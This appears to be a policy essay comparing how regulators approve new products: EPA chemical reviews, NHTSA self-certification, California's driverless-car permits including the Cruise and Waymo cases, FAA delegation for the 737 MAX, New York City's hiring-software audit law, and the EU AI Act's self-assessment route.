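The EPA says the 2016 amendments increased its workload about fivefold, because it used to make determinations on 20% of submissions and now makes them on all submissions. But companies filed about 640 notices a year in fiscal 2010 to 2015 and only about 210 a year in 2019 to 2024. By this measure, the number of chemicals needing a determination rose by about 60%, from 128 a year (a fifth of 640) to 210. Each one may take more work than before, and the EPA has had a backlog to clear, but the requirement to review everything doesn't fully explain the delays.

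The fall in filings also makes it harder to compare outcomes before and after 2016. If companies stopped submitting chemicals they expected the EPA to restrict, the chemicals still submitted would be safer on average. They might be riskier if companies instead stopped submitting cheap, routine chemicals because the process was no longer worth the trouble. The steepest fall came in 2019, three years after the law changed, so other causes may have contributed, such as the fees the 2016 law introduced.

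Fewer new chemicals now reach production too. Companies reported starting to make or import about 400 a year in fiscal 2011 to 2014, but only about 110 a year in 2021 to 2024. The public may have avoided some toxic chemicals or missed out on some useful ones, but we can't tell which from these counts.

None of these statistics measures the harm that either rule prevented. An order to wear gloves counts as a restriction even if the workers would have worn them anyway. To estimate what the old rule let through, the EPA could take a random sample of the chemicals it dropped from review before 2016, have laboratories test them, and see how many it would restrict today. Without such a study, we know that the new rule brought long delays but not how much it improved safety.

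### A faster route for small volumes

A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can still use a faster route by applying for a low-volume exemption. The EPA is supposed to decide within 30 days. It can grant the exemption only if it determines that the chemical won't present an unreasonable risk, and it may first require the company to accept limits on the chemical's use or disposal. The exemption covers only the company that applied, so another manufacturer has to file its own notice.

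Low-volume filings have become more common relative to premanufacture notices, rising from about 41% of the two combined in fiscal 2010–2015 to about 58% in 2019–2024. The later figures include changes to existing exemptions, so the real shift may be smaller.

The EPA also misses the 30-day deadline for exemption applications, but the queue is much shorter. At its 2024 pace, it would have needed about nine months to work through the exemption applications pending in April 2025, compared with about two years for the full notices. From June 2016 to April 2025, it granted 79% of the exemption applications it completed, but the denial rate varied widely by year, with none denied in 2019, 119 of 304 in 2022 and 15 of 190 in 2024.

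### Proposals to change the law again

Republicans in both houses of Congress drafted bills in early 2026 to speed up reviews. The House draft would make it harder for the EPA to ask for more time (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). The Senate draft would sort chemicals into faster and slower tracks and let outside bodies accredited by the EPA help with parts of a review. It would also create exemptions, including for chemicals that are even marginally less toxic than one already on the market (The New Lede, 2026, *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*). That exemption resembles the use of predicates for medical devices and would offer little protection if the older chemical was very toxic.

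People disagreed about whether the Senate draft would bring back approval by silence. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, testified that some provisions would let chemicals onto the market without a formal review, much as the 1976 law did. Bergeson & Campbell sees no such path except in the draft's "stewardship pathway". Freedhoff also warned that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year and that setting up the new programs would probably slow reviews.

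Congress put off the changes as the midterm elections approached. In September it extended the EPA's power to charge fees under the act, but only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals program. After the elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew this power but probably wouldn't make larger changes to the law.

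## Cars, driverless cars and the Boeing 737 MAX

Carmakers can sell a new model in the United States without a safety regulator's approval, whereas chemical companies can't make a new chemical until the EPA has ruled on it. The carmaker certifies that the model meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some models after they reach dealers. The same rules apply to driverless cars, although no federal standard covers how well they drive. California also requires permits for driverless cars. Airliners need federal approval, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

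### How carmakers certify their own models

The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023) chapter bans the sale of vehicles that don't meet federal standards and makes manufacturers certify that theirs do. Many of the standards are precise. For example, a backup camera's picture must appear within two seconds of the driver starting to reverse.

NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* explains that the agency issues no approvals, stickers or certificates. Each year it selects some vehicles and parts and pays independent laboratories to test them. It buys the vehicles from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't send in a specially prepared one. If a vehicle fails, the manufacturer can examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. If NHTSA's engineers still think the vehicle breaks the standard, the agency tells the manufacturer that it should begin a recall. The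 agency must hold a public hearing before making a final decision against a manufacturer that refuses.

NHTSA runs few tests. Its *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics* lists 118 vehicle tests between April 2024 and March 2025, along with 373 tests of equipment such as tires and child seats. In 2023, NHTSA ran 117 vehicle tests and 398 equipment tests. These figures count tests rather than models, and NHTSA doesn't give the number of failures alongside them, so we can't calculate the compliance rate from them.

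Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, or roughly 136,000 for each of the 118 vehicle tests. One test can reveal a lot about many cars, because copies of a model are nearly identical. But each test usually covers only one standard. If there were 300 models on sale and 40 standards to test, 118 tests would cover about 1% of the combinations of model and standard.

NHTSA can also order a recall for a dangerous defect in a car that meets every standard. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) shows that nearly 80% of vehicle recalls have a final remedy within 60 days. But owners have to bring their cars in, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that 67% of vehicles recalled from 2010 to 2014 were repaired.

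The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that weak training and guidance limited NHTSA's ability to set and enforce standards. The Center for Auto Safety's *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation* quotes a later finding that the defects office had missed its timeliness goals for all five types of investigation that auditors examined. According to NHTSA's budget request, its staff fell from 782 in fiscal 2025 to 590 in 2026. The agency asked for 544 in 2027, partly because some staff would move elsewhere in the department.

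When NHTSA is short of staff, it runs fewer tests, but few people notice because new models still reach dealers on time. Staff shortages at the EPA's chemicals office are more visible because companies wait longer and complain.

### Europe's approval before sale

The European Union lets providers of many high-risk AI systems assess their own products, but it requires approval for cars. Under "type approval", a manufacturer submits a representative vehicle for testing, and a national authority decides whether to approve the model. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved model.

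Approval before sale doesn't catch everything. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. About 8.5 million of these cars were in Europe, where authorities had approved them. The EPA had approved the American ones too, since US law requires approval for emissions, though not for safety.

The EU has since added more checks after sale. Each member country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there the year before. At that rate, the United States would test about 400 a year.

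Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan and colleagues compared serious injuries in cars built to European and American rules. They fitted statistical models to crashes in both places, then applied both models to the same set of crashes. For front and side crashes typical of the United States, they estimated a 2.3% risk of serious injury or death in European cars and 3.5% in American ones. For rollovers, they estimated a 12.8% risk in European cars and 7.1% in American ones.

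These results probably reflect the standards more than who checks that cars meet them. American and European regulators set different requirements, and drivers in the two places also buy different cars. A study of approval itself would have to hold the standard constant and vary only whether manufacturers needed permission.

### Who approves a driverless car

Federal standards cover a car's equipment and mostly assume that a person will drive it. If a company adds driving software and sensors to a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, the car can still meet the standards, and no federal agency has to approve the software. The company doesn't have to certify that the software drives well, because no federal standard covers that. NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a dangerous defect.

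A vehicle without ordinary controls may need an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox tried to avoid needing one in 2022 by certifying that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the standards. NHTSA investigated the certification. In August 2025 it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads and closed the investigation, and Zoox agreed to remove its statements that the vehicle complied. The company and the regulator had disagreed for three years about whether the rules allowed a car with no steering wheel.

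California uses agency sign-off. A company needs separate permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy its cars. California DMV (2021) announced deployment permits for Cruise and Waymo, and noted that commercial passenger service also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Expanding the service area takes another approval. Waymo got one in November 2025, when it was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News.

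California's rules from April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). That isn't enough to show that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000. If crashes happen at random, a system with three times as many injury crashes per mile would have a 57% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without one. The DMV therefore has to judge other evidence too, most of which comes from the company.

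### Cruise's suspension in 2023

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, lost its California permits because the DMV stopped trusting that evidence. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud because they hoped regulators would see it in the video.

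On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a crash.

Cruise had also omitted the dragging from crash reports to NHTSA. It agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and paid a further $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. These were small sums for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. It never restarted its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

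The permits didn't prevent the crash, but they let California stop the cars within 22 days without first proving in court that the software was defective. A state that required no permit would have had to find another legal basis, wait for NHTSA to act or rely on Cruise to stop voluntarily.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is now the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. It has published its own analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

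The company breaks down injury crashes per million miles by city:

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the benchmark. Waymo reasonably weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

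The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer. That measure depends less on the number of passengers, and Waymo calculated it without correcting for unreported crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from older data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%. Waymo's cars did slightly worse than humans in Austin, but they hadn't driven much there.

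Waymo's cars therefore seem very likely to injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. We can't conclude much about freeways from either analysis, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them and its driverless cars didn't use them during the period IIHS studied.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

In May 2026 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in California. They had passed ramp closure signs, according to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The company had paused freeway rides but later resumed them.

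The same kind of mistake happened again in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's recall filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

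On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said they came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing in these incidents.

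The ban applies only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was its second freeway halt in the state in 2026. City rides could continue because the DMV changed one condition of the permit instead of suspending it. This limited response makes sense for a company with a good record on city streets.

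Waymo filed two federal recalls on November 19, each appearing to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

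A fleet owner can update every car at once, so a software recall doesn't leave a third of the vehicles unrepaired. But the update may not fix the problem. In November NHTSA began examining whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the fix. It's harder to check that software will now recognize every stopped school bus than to check that a new brake part fits.

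These failures are compatible with Waymo's low injury rate. Thousands of Waymo cars run the same software, so they can repeat the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. A rare situation that the cars handle badly, such as a closed lane with people working in it, may barely affect an average over 271 million miles.

### Crash reports and federal legislation

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021, and California has required something similar since 2014. But IIHS points out that companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many miles they drive, or whether a human was at the wheel for those miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

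The reports also take a lot of work to use. IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded cases in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or there was no real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that people would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Until NHTSA changed its rules in 2025, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot.

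Crash reports miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo's closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so a regulator that relied only on crash reports might not have learned of them. According to Sierra Daily News, California's new rules call for broader data reporting, which may help.

Congress has tried for years to write a national law for driverless cars. The House passed a bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on its version. As of 2026, Congress still hadn't enacted a comprehensive law, according to the policy-tracking website PolicyRisk. A House discussion draft, the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2025), would have NHTSA draw up a plan of priorities for its vehicle safety rules and research, but the plan wouldn't by itself create a standard for driving software.

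### The 737 MAX: what the FAA delegated

An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has approved the design. This is formally agency sign-off, and Boeing took about five years to get it for the 737 MAX, from 2012 to 2017. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to act on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, and the FAA supervises their work. At the time of the MAX crashes, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing organization of about 1,500 people.

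The manufacturer writes plans for showing that the design meets each rule. The FAA decides which plans to check itself and which to delegate. For delegated plans, the authorized employees review the tests and calculations and sign that the design complies. The FAA relies on their findings when it approves the aircraft. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

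The MAX was also an update of a design that the FAA first approved in 1967, so the review focused on what had changed, much as a 510(k) review does. One change was larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward. They could push the nose up in some maneuvers, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, though the plane had two.

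Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and to move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for reviewing MCAS but later delegated the review to Boeing.

### What Boeing withheld

The inspector general found that Boeing didn't send certification documents to the FAA describing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they didn't.

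Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required them. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He later learned that MCAS could operate at low speeds but didn't correct what he had told the agency. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

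Congressional investigators found another warning that didn't reach the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly, until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia and killed 189 people. The FAA estimated afterwards that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had done so.

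Both Cruise and Boeing kept important facts from a regulator that was supposed to sign off. California found out within weeks and could stop a small fleet, while the FAA learned the full story only after 346 people had died. Delegation made this harder to prevent, because the people best placed to see the problem worked for Boeing. But delegation doesn't always make flying dangerous. From February 2009 to January 2025, US passenger airlines used mostly planes that the FAA had approved partly through delegation, and they had no crash that killed more than one person.

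### What has changed since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle gets too high. Pilots can overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input, and they face penalties for withholding it. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not pressure them. The agency also can't delegate work on a new and critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress kept delegation partly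 because the FAA would have needed far more engineers without it.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The new design rules couldn't have prevented this manufacturing failure. The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and capped MAX production at 38 planes a month. A month later, an expert panel that the 2020 law had created reported that some Boeing employees who did FAA work still had reason to fear retaliation.

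The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. In 2019 it took over the final safety check and certification of each new MAX. In September 2025 it agreed to let Boeing's employees issue the certificates every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. If the inspectors find more faults in their weeks than Boeing's employees find in theirs, the FAA will have some evidence that Boeing is being too lenient.

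## New York City's law on hiring software

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer can use regulated hiring software without the city's permission once an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the employer has posted the results and notified candidates. The city has no list of the software it regulates, whereas the FAA knew which airliners needed its approval even when it left most of the checking to Boeing. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so when researchers searched hundreds of employers' websites and found very few audits, they couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law.

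### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or candidates for promotion, if it plays a large enough part in the decision. A typical example is a program that ranks résumés and picks the top 50 for interviews. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must first post a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

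These conditions needn't slow hiring much once the audit is done. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that a general notice on the employer's jobs page is enough. An employer can therefore wait two weeks once rather than for every vacancy. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

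The city doesn't approve the auditors either. An auditor can't work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop the tool. But the employer or the vendor chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The law combines an outside audit with a duty to publish. The auditor reports figures but doesn't have to say that the tool meets a standard, so the law doesn't amount to third-party certification.

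### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 126 of 300 women (42%), the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

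US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or set any other minimum. If the tool had selected only 90 of the 300 women, their ratio would have been 0.6, and the employer could have kept using the tool under this law as long as it posted the figure, though other laws against discrimination would still have applied.

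The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of only 0.33.

The same example shows how much a tiny group can affect the results. A group of 16 Hispanic men and a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men both have the highest rate, 75%. If all four men in the smaller group had scored well instead of three, the highest rate would have been 100%, and nearly every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. Auditors can leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 is just over that limit.

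For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the highest scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, both impact ratios are 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% might still see almost no women, and the required figures wouldn't show this.

### 18 audits at 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers about five months after enforcement began and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

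Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit on its website might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use of the software. An employer can also lawfully send its notice by email, where the students wouldn't have seen it. Other explanations involve violations. The employer might never have heard of the law, might be using the software while still looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and decided not to post it. Some employers may have posted an audit where nobody was likely to find it.

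Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator can't find evidence that an employer complied, but also can't show that it had to. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit. The true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 18 did, and searching more websites wouldn't narrow the range. The EPA had a similar problem when it didn't know who was subject to its rules, but discharging polluted water at least leaves physical evidence, whereas outsiders can't see how a recruiter uses a score.

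### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer might rank applicants by a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40% of the total and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. The same people might get the jobs either way. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use identical software and have different duties because of how they describe their own procedures.

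The law also doesn't cover an earlier stage of hiring, when an employer uses software to search a bank of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply. People the software doesn't pick may not know the job exists. According to the DCWP, the employer needs neither an audit nor a notice at this stage, because the people being searched haven't yet applied for a specific job.

Employers have a financial reason to read the definition narrowly. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish bad results. Such a lawsuit could cost more than the fines, which are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, although they note that the law doesn't make clear whether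 each tool, applicant or job posting also counts as a separate violation. An employer that expects a bad result and thinks the city is unlikely to investigate could save money by declaring itself exempt.

Many rules let companies decide whether they are covered, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems. This is a bigger problem when a company that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. The city could ask every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the results, even if the employer thinks it's exempt. Officials could then inspect a random sample, as Massachusetts did with dry cleaners. They would learn how many employers use these tools, and a false statement would be easier to prove than a questionable reading of "substantially assist".

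### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. The team spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The city keeps no central collection, so they had to look through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy.

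Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap doesn't measure violations, because much of that software may only store applications and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

The ratios that employers publish look good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8. But employers with bad results have more reason to keep them private. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 80 get good results. If all 80 publish but only five of the other 20 do, 94% of the published audits will be good, compared with 80% of all audits.

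Missing data can also hide a problem. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city doesn't let auditors guess, so auditors have to leave these people out of the calculation and report how many there were. In the earlier example, the women's ratio was 0.84. Suppose the tool also screened 40 men and 60 women who didn't state their sex, and selected 20 of the men and 15 of the women. Including these people would lower the women's ratio to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this much difference in the real audits.

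Some audits combine data from several employers that use the same software. Suppose two employers each screen 100 men and 100 women. One selects 50 men and 30 women, and the other selects 50 men and 60 women. Women's selection rate is 0.6 times men's at the first employer, but 0.9 times men's in the combined audit. Both employers can post the combined result if they gave the auditor their data. This makes audits cheaper, but the result would mislead an applicant to the first employer.

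If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor can use test data instead. The DCWP hasn't set requirements for test data, though the summary has to explain where the data came from.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective".

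The DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When state auditors checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. City staff made little use of their formal workbook for such reviews or of the help available from the city's technology office.

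The 17 potential problems may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies, since one company could account for several, and a full investigation might clear some companies. The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU that listed employers with published audits, so it could not catch an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious violation.

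The city mostly relies on complaints to enforce the law, but it has made complaining difficult. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's guidance also asks people to give the name and type of the tool in their complaint. Candidates who never got a notice have the best grounds to complain, but they probably won't know that the employer used a tool.

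The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which is unsurprising given how little it had looked. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more help from technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

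### Objections from employers and advocates

Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warned that the law could significantly reduce efficiency, often the main reason employers use these tools. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, describes how complex it is for employers to comply with New York City's law alongside different rules elsewhere, such as an Illinois law that has required notices about AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

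The law also makes employers responsible for software they usually don't control. Most lease it from a vendor that may hold the data an auditor needs but has no duty to arrange an audit. A large bank can probably insist on one before signing a contract, but a small firm may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

Another reasonable complaint is that employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. If recruiters reading résumés would produce a ratio of 0.7 for women, a tool with a ratio of 0.84 would be an improvement, but applicants would see only the tool's figure and might avoid the fairer employer.

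Civil rights advocates think the law requires too little. Its mandatory calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying helped exclude these categories and shaped the definition of a covered tool. They also object to news reports and statements by employers and vendors that present an audit as proof that a tool is unbiased.

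Some of the objections are about vagueness. During the rulemaking, one commenter asked for more examples of software that the law wouldn't cover (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2022). The final definition is still vague enough that a cautious employer would pay for an audit it may not need, while a less cautious one can skip the audit with little risk.

### Enforcement in 2026

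The department has become more aggressive since January 2026, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

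Hiring software doesn't seem to have been the department's main target so far. Its early priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The settlements highlighted in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* involved fast-food and retail workers and delivery apps. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have made the news in 2026, though the city could have settled cases quietly.

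That may change. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. But more staff will mostly help the department find mistakes in what employers publish, unless it starts looking for employers that have published nothing.

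## The EU AI Act: providers assess their own systems

New York holds employers responsible for hiring software that they mostly lease, while the European Union's AI Act puts most of the duties on the "provider", the company that develops the software or sells it under its own name. The provider of a program that scores job applicants will have to assess it thoroughly before selling it, and the assessment covers far more than a bias audit. The provider certifies the result itself, without needing an agency or outside auditor to agree.

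These duties don't start until December 2, 2027, so there is no compliance record yet. In August 2026, the EU began enforcing the Act's separate rule for general-purpose models.

### How a provider approves its own product

The Act's strictest rules for products that companies may still sell apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example. The provider of a job-scoring tool will go through these steps, which the Act calls "internal control":

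1. It works out what could go wrong, such as the tool ranking older applicants too low, then tests for these problems and reduces them. It also checks the training data for bias.
2. It writes a technical file that describes the design, the data, the test results and how people can oversee the tool.
3. It sets up a quality system, with written procedures for matters such as testing, handling data and correcting faults.
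4. It checks that the quality system meets the Act's requirements, that the file shows the tool does too, and that the company really developed the tool as the file describes.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers.
6. It registers the tool in an EU database and can then start selling it.
7. It monitors how the tool performs in use and reports serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

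The provider never has to wait for an official's answer. Preparation may take months, but an outside assessment would add to that time. Under the EU's medical device rules, such assessments commonly take more than a year.

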